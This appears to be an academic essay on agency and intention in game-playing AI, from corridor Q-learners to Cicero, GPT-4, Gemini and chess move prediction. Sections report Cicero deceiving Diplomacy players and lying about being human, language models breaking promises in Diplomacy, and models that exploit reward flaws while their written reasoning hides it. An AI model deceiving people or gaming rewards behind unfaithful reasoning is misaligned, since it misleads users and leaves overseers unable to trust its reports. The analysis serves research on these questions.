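Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes the stronger claim that agents that use a model to search forward can act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. A model-based agent in the corridor represents the fact that the key opens the door, and uses it to choose the step left. The Q-learner also steps left because the key opens the door, but nothing in its table represents that fact.

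Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed and habitual control. They train an animal to work for some food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the animal keeps working for it. The equivalent test in the corridor would be to set the reward for the door to 0. As with changing the lock, a model-based agent that had the new value would immediately have no reason to fetch the key, while the Q-learner would keep fetching it for a while. An agent's design doesn't settle which kind of control it has, because networks built without a model, like the Sokoban player, can learn to plan.

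Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that Butlin's account describes goal-directed control rather than acting for reasons. When someone reaches for a cup, their brain may calculate the results of possible arm movements using states that the person can neither experience nor reflect on. Those states are hardly the person's reasons. Dung thinks that a reason has to belong to the whole agent, and suggests that an agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Forward search in a game like the corridor falls far short of this standard.

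*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of any agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to model what would happen if it acted differently. By that standard, the Q-learner isn't an agent.

### Intent without forecasting

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue that an agent can intend an outcome without forecasting it. They liken a trained model-free agent, which only looks up its next action, to the fast, intuitive System 1 in human thought, as opposed to the slow, analytical System 2, though they warn that psychologists dispute this division. People do a great deal out of habit, and philosophers such as Davidson hold that habitual actions can be intentional even without deliberation.

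The argument relies on an everyday notion of intention that Quillien and German tested in 2021 with good results. They say that someone intended an outcome if their attitude towards it caused it, a definition that doesn't mention planning or prediction. Ashton and Franklin say that reinforcement learners have the necessary aims because they have a reward function. They add that intending an end includes intending the necessary means, so a program that recommends videos to keep people watching might intend to change its users' tastes if it needs to do so to succeed.

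The folk definition, as stated, is too broad. It covers the case of Davidson's climber, who wanted to be safe and whose attitude caused him to be safe, but who let go of the rope by accident. A defender would have to say which ways of causing the outcome count, a problem Davidson gave up on.

Ashton and Franklin also suggest a test based on disappointment, drawing on R. A. Duff's idea that people intend the effects without which they would regard their action as a failure. The Q-learning rule contains something like this, because it compares what happened with what the agent's estimates predicted. If the last step ends the game without opening the door or earning a reward, the difference is 0 − 10, or −10. If the agent reaches the left-hand end and finds no key, it is in a state it has never been in before, where every estimate is still 0, so the difference is −7.29. If the key makes no sound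 when the agent picks it up, the difference is 0. So the door and the key pass the test, and the sound fails, as it did under Ward and colleagues' definition.

However, the difference would also be −10 if the door opened but the reward didn't arrive, and 0 if the reward arrived while the door stayed shut. So the test seems to show that the agent is aiming for the reward rather than for opening the door. Also, a trained agent that has stopped learning no longer calculates the difference.

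Ashton and Franklin concede that model-free agents may count as intentional only together with the environment they were trained in. They compare such an agent to a person who can solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but can't explain the solution without the puzzle in front of them. But that person still wants to solve the puzzle when it is out of sight. If an agent's intention exists only when we include its training environment, it is doubtful that the intention belongs to the agent.

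### Whether the reward is the agent's attitude

In the corridor, the reward function is part of the game. The agent receives rewards but doesn't contain the rule that produces them, and designers could delete that rule after training without changing any of the agent's steps. It is hard to see how the rule could be the agent's attitude when it is outside the agent and has no effect on what the agent now does.

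Ward (2025) points out in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a trained agent may not adopt its reward function as its goal. In CoinRun, only the coin earned a reward, yet the trained agent ran past it. If the reward function were the agent's goal, we would have to say that the agent wanted the coin but skilfully avoided it.

Butlin's account has a related difficulty. Training kept the CoinRun agent's habits because they led to the coin's reward, so its history suggests that the agent failed to achieve its goal when it ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues describe the same run as successfully pursuing a different goal. A goal fixed by history can therefore differ from one inferred from behaviour, and anyone who says that training gave the agent a goal has to say which kind they mean.

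The agent's learned estimates are a better candidate for an attitude because they are inside the agent and cause its steps. But the estimate of 10 for the last step is no more about the door than about the reward that comes with it. We can call it an attitude towards opening the door only if any internal state that tends to bring about an outcome counts as an attitude. Dennett could accept this, but Searle would say we were again describing a tool in terms of our own purposes.

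### Learning, design and evolution

Dennett asked why Dretske required learning, when evolution or a designer could set up the same link between an internal state and behaviour. One answer is that without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents. So would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in summer and which must therefore have some state correlated with the season. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself and suggests that agents might also need some independence from what their designers knew.

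This helps distinguish the Q-learner from the thermostat, since the corridor's designers didn't need to know the route. But it doesn't distinguish learning from evolution, because natural selection involves no knowledge that could be passed on. Butlin treats learning and evolution as similar. Selection preserves traits because of their effects on reproduction, much as training preserves a network's settings because of their effects on feedback.

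Suppose a programmer made thousands of random tables for the corridor, kept those that opened the door soonest, copied them with small changes and repeated the process. No table would learn during its own runs. Yet the programmer could end up with a table that makes the same moves as the Q-learner's, and that was kept because stepping left made the door reachable later. Saying that only the Q-learner had a goal would be arbitrary. Selecting behaviour for its later effects seems to be what matters, whether or not we call that learning.

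Dennett also uses evolution against Searle. As *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* explains, he accepts that a computer's intentionality is derived but argues that ours is too, because natural selection in effect designed us to preserve our genes. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's arguments fail to show that human thoughts lack original intentionality.

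Dennett's comparison is still useful even if that reply is right. A person's hunger is their own even though evolution gave it to them, so an agent's goal could also be its own even if it came from outside. But the comparison doesn't prove that the agent has a goal. The bird liked the taste of the pellets before it learned to look for red ones, whereas the corridor agent had nothing comparable before its designers decided what to reward.

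### Whether a sub-goal can be the agent's own

Even if opening the door is only the designers' goal, getting the key might be the agent's own. The designers rewarded only opening the door, and the agent learned by trial and error that it had to go left first. Similarly, an employee sent to fetch a file might find the cabinet locked and decide, without being told, to look for the key.

The comparison is imperfect because the employee has agreed to run the errand, perhaps to keep the job, so getting the key serves an end the employee has adopted. In the corridor, the key's value comes entirely from the reward for opening the door. If opening the door isn't one of the agent's goals, the agent has no reason to want the key. The sub-goal is the agent's own in the sense that the agent discovered it, but that doesn't make it an intention.

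Cases where agents act against their designers' wishes are harder for Searle to explain. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the designers wanted agents to open chests, so the agents that gathered useless keys were not carrying out anyone's purpose. If their apparent goal came from a person, it is unclear from whom. Searle could reply that the agents had no goal and were only faulty tools, just as a broken thermostat that overheats a room has no desire for heat. This reply is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that an agent's apparent goals are always somebody's real ones.

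### Dung's five dimensions

Part of the dispute arises because people expect a single answer to whether something is an agent. Dung instead proposes five separate scales of agency. One is "intentionality", which here means acting for reasons.

| Dimension | What raises the score | The corridor's Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations; at a high level, comparing the values of possible outcomes | Minimal at most |
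| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt; learning, and developing goals that the designer didn't supply | Acts unprompted and learns, but only one task |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help, especially the physical world | Low, because its world is virtual |
| Planning | Learning that some steps pay off later; at a high level, making long-term plans | Minimal |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons | None |

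The placements in the last column follow from Dung's descriptions. The Q-learner gets some credit for planning because Dung, following Butlin, counts any learned sensitivity to later rewards, even if the agent never considers a sequence of future actions. It gets none for intentionality because Dung requires beliefs to be separate enough from desires that the same belief can combine with different desires, and the Q-learner's table stores only a single estimate that mixes the two.

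Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for any agency. Beyond that minimum, if one system scores higher on planning and another on efficacy, neither has more agency overall. On this view, one can agree with Butlin that the Q-learner has a learned sensitivity to later rewards, and with his critics that it doesn't act for reasons.

Dung wants an account that is neutral about where agency comes from, but excludes planning that is entirely built in because it isn't flexible enough. A program with a complete hand-written model of chess could then plan 20 moves ahead and get no credit on Dung's scale for planning. Yet such a program can respond to positions that its programmers never saw, so built-in planning can be flexible.

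### Agency and moral status

Whether an agent's goals are its own matters to philosophers who ask if it could have moral status, that is, matter morally for its own sake. Suppose an agent is trained to open a door, and someone changes the lock so that it fails. If only the designers want the door open, the failure frustrates only them, but if the agent wants it open too, the failure might also be bad for the agent.

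According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) treat agency as another possible basis for moral status. They set aside simple learners, such as those that play tic-tac-toe, and consider three more demanding kinds of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject those states, and a rational agent can judge whether they are justified and adopt principles. They claim only a realistic possibility that such agency is enough for moral status and that AI systems will have it by about 2035.

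Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, base their case for intentional agents on the idea that an agent's life goes better when its desires are satisfied, even if it doesn't feel the satisfaction. Some philosophers think, for instance, that people can be harmed after death if their desires are frustrated. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that on some dispositional accounts of belief and desire, even a simple reinforcement learner could have both.

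But a disposition to act may not be the kind of desire that matters for well-being. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a philosopher's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, though he finds nothing attractive about doing so. It is doubtful that he is better off each time he succeeds. They suggest that finding an action attractive might require the disposition to come from reasoning towards an aim, which would exclude pure habit. By that standard, the Q-learner's step left is more like the man's reaching for the radio than like a desire whose satisfaction could benefit it.

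Dung doesn't endorse the claim that agency grounds moral status, but uses the five dimensions of agency to clarify it. Minimal goal-directedness would be necessary but not sufficient, because an agent that seeks and avoids nothing has no interests of this kind. Long-term planning might matter to whether ending an agent is wrong, since death is bad partly because it frustrates long-term goals. Reflection might matter most, because an agent that endorses its own interests has begun to care about them. Ward makes agency only one of three necessary conditions for being a person, along with understanding other minds and self-awareness.

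None of these authors infers consciousness from agency. Dung defines all five dimensions without mentioning experience, partly because consciousness is hard to investigate and including it would make agency equally hard to identify. An unconscious system could conceivably score the maximum on every scale, though whether one could exist is an open question. Long and colleagues treat consciousness and agency as separate routes to moral status. They list minimal agency as one of 14 possible indicators of consciousness, drawn from several competing theories.

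They also leave open whether beliefs and desires require experience. On one theory that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If that theory is right, researchers couldn't use an agent's desire for the door as evidence that the agent is conscious, because they would first have to show that it can feel pleasure.

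## Game players that state their plans in words

The corridor agent can't answer Anscombe's question "Why?", but some game players can. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game of Diplomacy in which Meta's program Cicero attacked a human player after agreeing not to. When the player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected the player to betray it. We would usually accept this answer as a person's reason, but a program that has learned from millions of human messages can produce a plausible reason for almost any move. Its answer is good evidence of a reason only if whatever caused the move also shaped the answer.

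### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers just before the First World War and compete for regions called supply centres. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all of them submit their orders at once. Units can support those of other players, so everyone needs allies, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) entered the AI Cicero in 40 online games without telling its 82 opponents that it was an AI. Cicero scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

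Cicero consisted mainly of a planner and a language model, connected by what its designers called an "intent". This was a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. Each turn went as follows:

1. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far. It assumed that people play much as others have in similar situations, but lean towards moves that benefit them.
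2. It chose Cicero's own moves as the best response to these predictions.
3. From the moves the other player seemed likely to make, it picked the ones that would be best for Cicero.
4. The language model wrote a message to fit both sets of moves.
5. Filters removed nonsense, messages that contradicted the intent, and messages likely to make Cicero's planned moves less valuable, such as one that revealed an attack.
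6. Cicero recalculated its intents after every message it sent or received. When the negotiation ended, it played the latest ones.

To learn step 4, the language model needed examples of human messages labelled with the moves each message implied. The moves players later made were unreliable labels because players lie and change their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another model on turns where the players seemed truthful, and used it to predict the implied moves. In effect, Cicero learned to write what an honest player with the same plans would write.

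Cicero's intents affected its messages. Experts judged that 93% of its messages fitted its plan, compared with 83% for a version that received the state of the board but no intents. When the researchers changed the intent but not the board, the messages changed to match.

Cicero's promises had much less influence on its moves. In step 2, it chose the action *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + λ ln τ(a)

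Here u(a) is Cicero's expected result after the action, τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose it after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. Suppose a person would be 100 times as likely to keep a certain promise as to break it. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the conversation gives keeping the promise an advantage of only 0.003 × 4.6, or about 0.014. If winning outright is worth 1, Cicero would break the promise for a gain of 0.02. It gave conversations more weight when predicting other players' actions.

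### Whether Cicero deceived people deliberately

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park and colleagues disagreed after reading the transcripts of its games. In their main example, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed this. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before the promise to England.

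Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than telling the truth, which they say doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classes Cicero as deceptive because of its effects on other players, even though its designers aimed for honesty. Cicero could meet such a definition without intending to deceive anyone. Park and colleagues go further by saying that Cicero never intended to keep its promise to England.

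Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, said that its messages always matched the moves it was planning at the time, but that it sometimes changed its mind. If so, according to the blog post *we need to talk about cicero*, Cicero could have planned the North Sea invasion while writing to Germany, switched to supporting England while writing to England, and then switched back. The post calls this reading absurd and argues that something that changes its plans every few seconds doesn't properly intend anything. On that view, Cicero intended neither to keep its promise to England nor to break it.

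The promise may also have had no plan behind it. An intent listed moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to, so it couldn't fully represent a promise about what Cicero would do if a third player invaded. The filter for messages that contradicted the intent caught only 65% of them in a test. Cicero's intent when it wrote to England would be better evidence than the transcript. An intent that included helping Germany to invade would support Park and colleagues, and one that included defending England would support Lewis.

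In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this lie built trust, which served the goal of winning. But Cicero's intents contained only moves on the board, so they could not include trying to pass for human. A simpler explanation is that the language model had learned how people excuse an absence.

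Players' impressions don't establish whether Cicero's messages were honest. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which people knew that they might be playing against Cicero. People thought that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet an automatic detector found broken commitments in only 0.8% of the messages Cicero sent to people, and in 1.5% of the messages people sent to each other. About half of the broken commitments it reported were errors, and it counted honest changes of plan, so the difference is uncertain. But people also missed most lies, spotting only five of the 45 deliberate lies that other people told them.

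Park and colleagues also say that deception helped Cicero win, but Wongkamjan and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be due to chance, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. But people may be easier to fool than copies of Cicero.

### Whether an "intent" is an intention

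Cicero comes closest to Davidson's account. Its predictions about other players work somewhat like beliefs, its estimates of how good each position is work somewhat like desires, and together they cause its moves. Cicero stores the two separately, whereas the corridor agent's table combines them. The intent is the result of weighing these reasons, not the reason for the move.

Cicero does worse on Bratman's account. It acts on an intent that is still in place when the negotiation ends, but until then any message can lead it to replace that intent. The small weight on past conversation gives its plans a little stability, though far less than a person's plans have when they refuse to reconsider a decision. Half of each intent is also about what another player will do, which is closer to a hopeful prediction than to a commitment.

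For Anscombe, the answer to "Why?" would have to give the purpose of the move. The intent recorded which moves Cicero planned but not what they were for, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions. After attacking a player, Cicero told them it had expected a betrayal. This may have been true, since its planner did predict other players' moves. But the language model wrote the reply from the conversation, the board and a set of planned moves, with no record of why the planner had chosen the attack.

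### GPT-4 and the banana

Ward and colleagues tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with their behavioural definition of intention rather than relying on the program's explanations. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once, and the user then asked what to have for breakfast.

| What the user adds | What GPT-4 does | Verdict |
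|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hints at a long yellow fruit and asks the user to guess it | Starting point |
| A suggestion of a banana | Agrees and stops hinting | It intended the user to say "banana" |
| A suggestion of an apple | Agrees, then hints at a yellow fruit that monkeys love | It did not intend the user to say "apple" |

The apple control shows that GPT-4 doesn't stop hinting just because the user has named a fruit. In another version, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. It wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". Getting the user to say "monkey" was therefore a sub-goal, like the key in the corridor, and here GPT-4's behaviour matched its stated plan.

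The test gives a stranger result for a translation request. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text into English, and it did. The text was instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so by the definition it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues call this verdict naive and suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention of C-4 made it put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have intended to teach the user.

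The verdict is doubtful even on the second explanation. GPT-4 might have aimed only to translate, with the user's new knowledge as a side effect. The added sentence also both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A control like the apple would separate these two changes. If GPT-4 also refused when the user mentioned C-4 without claiming to know how to make it, the guarantee would not explain the change in its behaviour.

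### Betrayal, delusion and panic

Newer language models can play whole games without special training, and they write about their plans as they go. Researchers often describe the results in psychological terms, which can suggest more than they observed.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had four general-purpose models each play France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another checked them against France's next orders. The "betrayal rate" ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. This rate measures mismatches between promises and orders, as judged by a language model. In a check on 50 messages, different runs of the judge agreed 84% of the time.

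The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understood which promises would disadvantage them most. But a player can often stay neutral by doing nothing, while supporting a unit requires exactly the right order. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and these often included support orders. Some of the apparent betrayals were probably failed attempts to help, although these error rates seem too low to explain most of them.

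*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report from Google, describes how its model Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built a program that gave the model information from the game's memory and turned its choices into button presses. The model's instructions were to beat the game. It kept written lists of its current goals, and a second copy of the model reviewed its play every 25 turns.

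Like the corridor agent, Gemini had to fetch keys, and it searched three floors of a mansion for the one to a locked gym. It could have learned to do this from descriptions of the game in its training data. It gave better evidence that it could work out for itself how to reach a goal when a timing problem in Zhang's program trapped its character on a slope. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini escaped by using a move that flies the player to another town. This trap can't occur in the ordinary game, so Gemini can't have read the solution anywhere.

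Google also reports a "delusion". A thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes of the game, he wants an item called TEA. Gemini spent many hours looking for the TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. A false belief about the game would explain this without anything like a psychiatric delusion. Such mistakes could also get into Gemini's written goals and summaries, which it kept rereading. Gemini's persistence looks like commitment in Bratman's sense, but a person can usually drop a plan that plainly isn't working.

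The evidence that Gemini felt "panic" while playing Pokémon is even weaker. When its Pokémon were weak, it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it must heal them or escape at once. During these stretches its reasoning seemed to get worse, and it sometimes stopped using a tool for finding routes. Google's report puts "panic" in quotation marks and says that the model simulates it. People watching the game, including viewers of the live stream, noticed the correlation, but the report doesn't measure its size. The repeated sentences might have crowded out other considerations, or dangerous situations might just be harder to reason about. Neither explanation requires Gemini to feel anything. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by inserting the same sentences when its Pokémon were healthy.

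Sometimes a model describes its own play accurately, but the description doesn't affect how it plays. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that in simulated nuclear crises, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly noted that it was failing to predict its opponents, but continued to play as before. Gemini claimed to be reasoning pragmatically while trying to appear irrational. Its opponents did find it hard to predict, but they would have even if it had merely been erratic.

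### How far to trust stated reasons

Experimenters can test a model's explanation by secretly influencing its choice and checking whether the explanation mentions the influence. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for instance by hinting that the user favoured a wrong answer. The models' explanations almost never mentioned these influences, which lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. Park and colleagues describe another case from this work, in which a model gave elaborate reasons for suspecting someone of a crime when it had chosen the suspect based on race.

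Later models write out long reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six environments where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments the flaw appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. A game player trained by reward could likewise learn a trick that never appears in its stated plans.

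People misreport their reasons too. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph before asking why. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they often explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details found only in the face they had rejected.

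The experimenters chose influences that were likely to go unreported, so these percentages don't show whether people or models are more reliable. But the human results do show that people can explain a choice falsely and still have intentions, since the shoppers meant to pick the best stockings. So when a model leaves a hint out of its reasoning, that is evidence that the reasoning is not a full record of causes, but not that the model lacks aims.

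Written reasoning also differs from an explanation given afterwards, because the model produces it before acting and can use it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues measured how often reasoning affected a model's answers by comparing its answers with and without the reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Researchers could run a similar test on Gemini by deleting every mention of the TEA from its goals and summaries. If Gemini kept searching anyway, the written goal was not sustaining the search.

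## What makes play human-like, and how it is measured

Cicero's message about being on the phone with its girlfriend could pass for a person's, but a program can also seem human through its moves alone. Alan Turing tried this with chess in 1948, two years before he published the conversation game now called the Turing test. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) examines his description of the experiment, which comes at the end of a report unpublished in his lifetime.

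Turing's experiment needs three men. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a "paper machine", a set of rules for choosing moves that he follows by hand. C plays against either A or the paper machine in another room, and only the moves pass between them. Turing wrote that C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing", and added that he had done a version of the experiment.

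The game compares the moves that a person and a machine choose. C can't see or hear the opponent, because Turing thought physical features should not affect a judgement of intelligence. C also can't see how the opponent chooses a move. Turing wanted B to be good at mathematics and chess so that he could work the machine fairly fast, perhaps because long delays would have shown C that the opponent was a machine.

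The reason the human players had to be poor is less obvious. Temtsin and Bartneck point to research suggesting that weaker players rely more on searching possible moves, and stronger players more on recognising familiar positions. If so, a poor player who is concentrating hard does something fairly close to what the machine does, and the game also tests how far people can resemble machines. A simpler explanation is that Turing expected the paper machine to play only "a not very bad game of chess", and C would soon have noticed if the human opponent was much stronger.

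### Six meanings of "human-like"

Researchers still disagree about what they are trying to build. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, quote one definition that requires an agent to be indistinguishable from human players and another that requires it to give the feeling that a person controls it. Other researchers use "human-like" for properties that nobody has to notice. The main meanings are:

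| Meaning | What the agent has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming to be controlled by a person | Convince people who watch it or play against it | It runs into a wall and keeps running |
| Moving as a person would in the real world | Use its body as we use ours | It opens a door with the back of its hand |
| Making people's choices | Choose what players choose in the same situation | It makes a brilliant move that no one at that level would find |
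| Sharing human limits | React, aim and make mistakes within the human range | It hits every target the moment it appears |
| Showing an individual style | Play recognisably like one person or type of player | It plays like an average of everybody |
| Deciding by a similar process | Reach its choices in the way people do | It looks up every move in a table |

An agent can be human-like in one of these ways and not in another. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe a character in the fantasy game Diablo that leaves a trail of ice, which a player may use just to draw shapes on the ground. Nobody would do this in a real dungeon full of monsters, but it strongly suggests that a person is at the controls. It also achieves nothing in the game, so an agent trained only to win would not be rewarded for it.

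Human-likeness also differs from the believability of a fictional character. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a list of seven qualities that make a character believable, including personality, emotion, social relationships and change over time. A dragon can have all seven without resembling a person. In one of the Elder Scrolls games, players found a very human trick, which was to put a basket over a shopkeeper's head and steal without being seen. A shopkeeper who allows this is not a believable character.

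### Predicting the next chess move

The usual automatic measure of human-likeness in chess is move-matching accuracy, which is how often a program's first choice in positions from real games is the move the person played. Measuring it requires many recorded games, and the website Lichess has more than a billion.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) first tested how well ordinary chess programs predict human moves. The usual way to weaken a program is to limit how far ahead it searches. They limited Stockfish to 15 search depths, and it predicted 33% to 41% of human moves. The deepest version was the best predictor even of weak players' moves, although it played far better than they did. Limiting the depth brought Stockfish's results closer to those of weak players without making its moves more like theirs. Versions of Leela, the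 program whose look-ahead Jenner and colleagues studied, predicted at most 46% of human moves.

The researchers then built Maia, which uses a network like Leela's but learns from human games instead of from playing itself. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players in a narrow range of ratings. A chess rating measures a player's strength, and the average on Lichess is about 1500. The best version predicted nearly 53% of moves, and each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from.

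Later programs have improved on this slowly. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several on the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model that, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, had no special training in chess. The positions come from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Allie. They exclude each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and all moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports that, on slower games, a smaller program's top choice matched the human move 55.2% of the time, and its five most likely moves included the human move 91% of the time.

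No program could match close to 100% of human moves, because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Suppose that 60% of players in a position recapture a piece and 40% overlook a threat and blunder. A program that always recaptures will match 60% of them, which is the best possible score, but it never blunders. A program that blunders 40% of the time plays more like people do, but it will match a given player only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of the time. For this reason, some researchers also score programs on the probability they gave to the move that the person played, which rewards a program for giving the blunder a 40% probability.

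### Playing against the clock

Leaving out hurried moves removes some of the most human play. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical networks, one of which received the players' remaining time and recent pace. With less than 5% of their time left, people made serious mistakes on 11.6% of moves. The network with the clock did so on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first network false readings that showed plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0% on the same positions. This shows that the network responds to the clock, not just to the kinds of position that arise late in a game.

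A larger version of their network predicted 57.9% of moves in the kind of position used in Maia-3's tests, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3. When they included very fast games and moves in time trouble, the gap grew from 0.4 percentage points to 1.3, and it was nearly 5 points for moves made with the least time left. Maia-3 had not trained on such moves, so the wider gap is partly due to a difference in training data.

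The network without the clock also predicted that players in severe time trouble would think for 3.1 seconds on average, but they took 1.2. A program that paced itself this way could choose ordinary human moves and still be recognisable as a program. Zhang and colleagues had already trained Allie to predict when people think for longer and when they resign. They then made it search further when a person would probably think for longer, and in online games its strength was within 49 rating points of its opponents' on average.

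### Human moves without human thinking

Predicting people's moves well doesn't show that a program chooses moves the way people do. People often work out what might happen several moves ahead, but letting Maia search ahead made it 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting their moves. Maia normally runs its network once and picks the move a human player seems most likely to make. That single pass may still involve some look-ahead, as Jenner and colleagues found in Leela.

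Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tries to model recognition and calculation separately. Maia-3 suggests 16 moves that a person might consider, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network combines the two. For fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. It helped most where Maia-3's favourite move had a tactical flaw that the human player avoided, which suggests that the player had calculated something. (Carlson first had to remove computer programs and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. They made up at least 76% of the data at this level.)

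The gains were below 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, but this doesn't show that they calculate less, because Carlson had Stockfish's evaluations for few of their games. Stockfish also examines far more positions than any grandmaster could, so Matilda can at best predict what a player's calculation will find, not how the player carries it out.

### Comparing paths

Move matching is hard to use in most video games. In *Human-like AI in Strategy Games*, van Ham (2025) points out that people and agents rarely face exactly the same situation in a complex game. The same strategy can also involve different moves, some of which may be shared with other strategies. Researchers therefore often compare whole trajectories.

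One common measure is dynamic time warping, which pairs up the steps of two trajectories in order. Every step must have a partner, but one step can pair with several consecutive steps in the other trajectory. The distance is the smallest total gap between partners that any such pairing allows.

The Wasserstein distance compares how much time two trajectories spend in each place, regardless of the order of their visits. Each trajectory is like a heap of sand of weight 1, spread over the places it visits. The distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the weight of sand times how far it moves.

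Suppose a person walks through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four agents take these paths:

| Agent's path | Warping distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (the same path) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 (pauses at the start) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 (jerks back once) | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (walks the path backwards) | 8 | 0 |

For the agent that pauses, time warping pairs both of its zeros with the person's single zero, so the time-warping distance is 0. But the agent spends 40% of its steps at position 0 and 20% at each of the others, while the person spends 25% at each. To match the person, we have to move a share of 0.15 from position 0 to 1, 0.10 from 1 to 2 and 0.05 from 2 to 3, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.30. For the agent that walks backwards, the best pairing has gaps of 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the time-warping distance is 8. But the Wasserstein distance is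 0, because the agent and the person spend the same share of their steps at each position.

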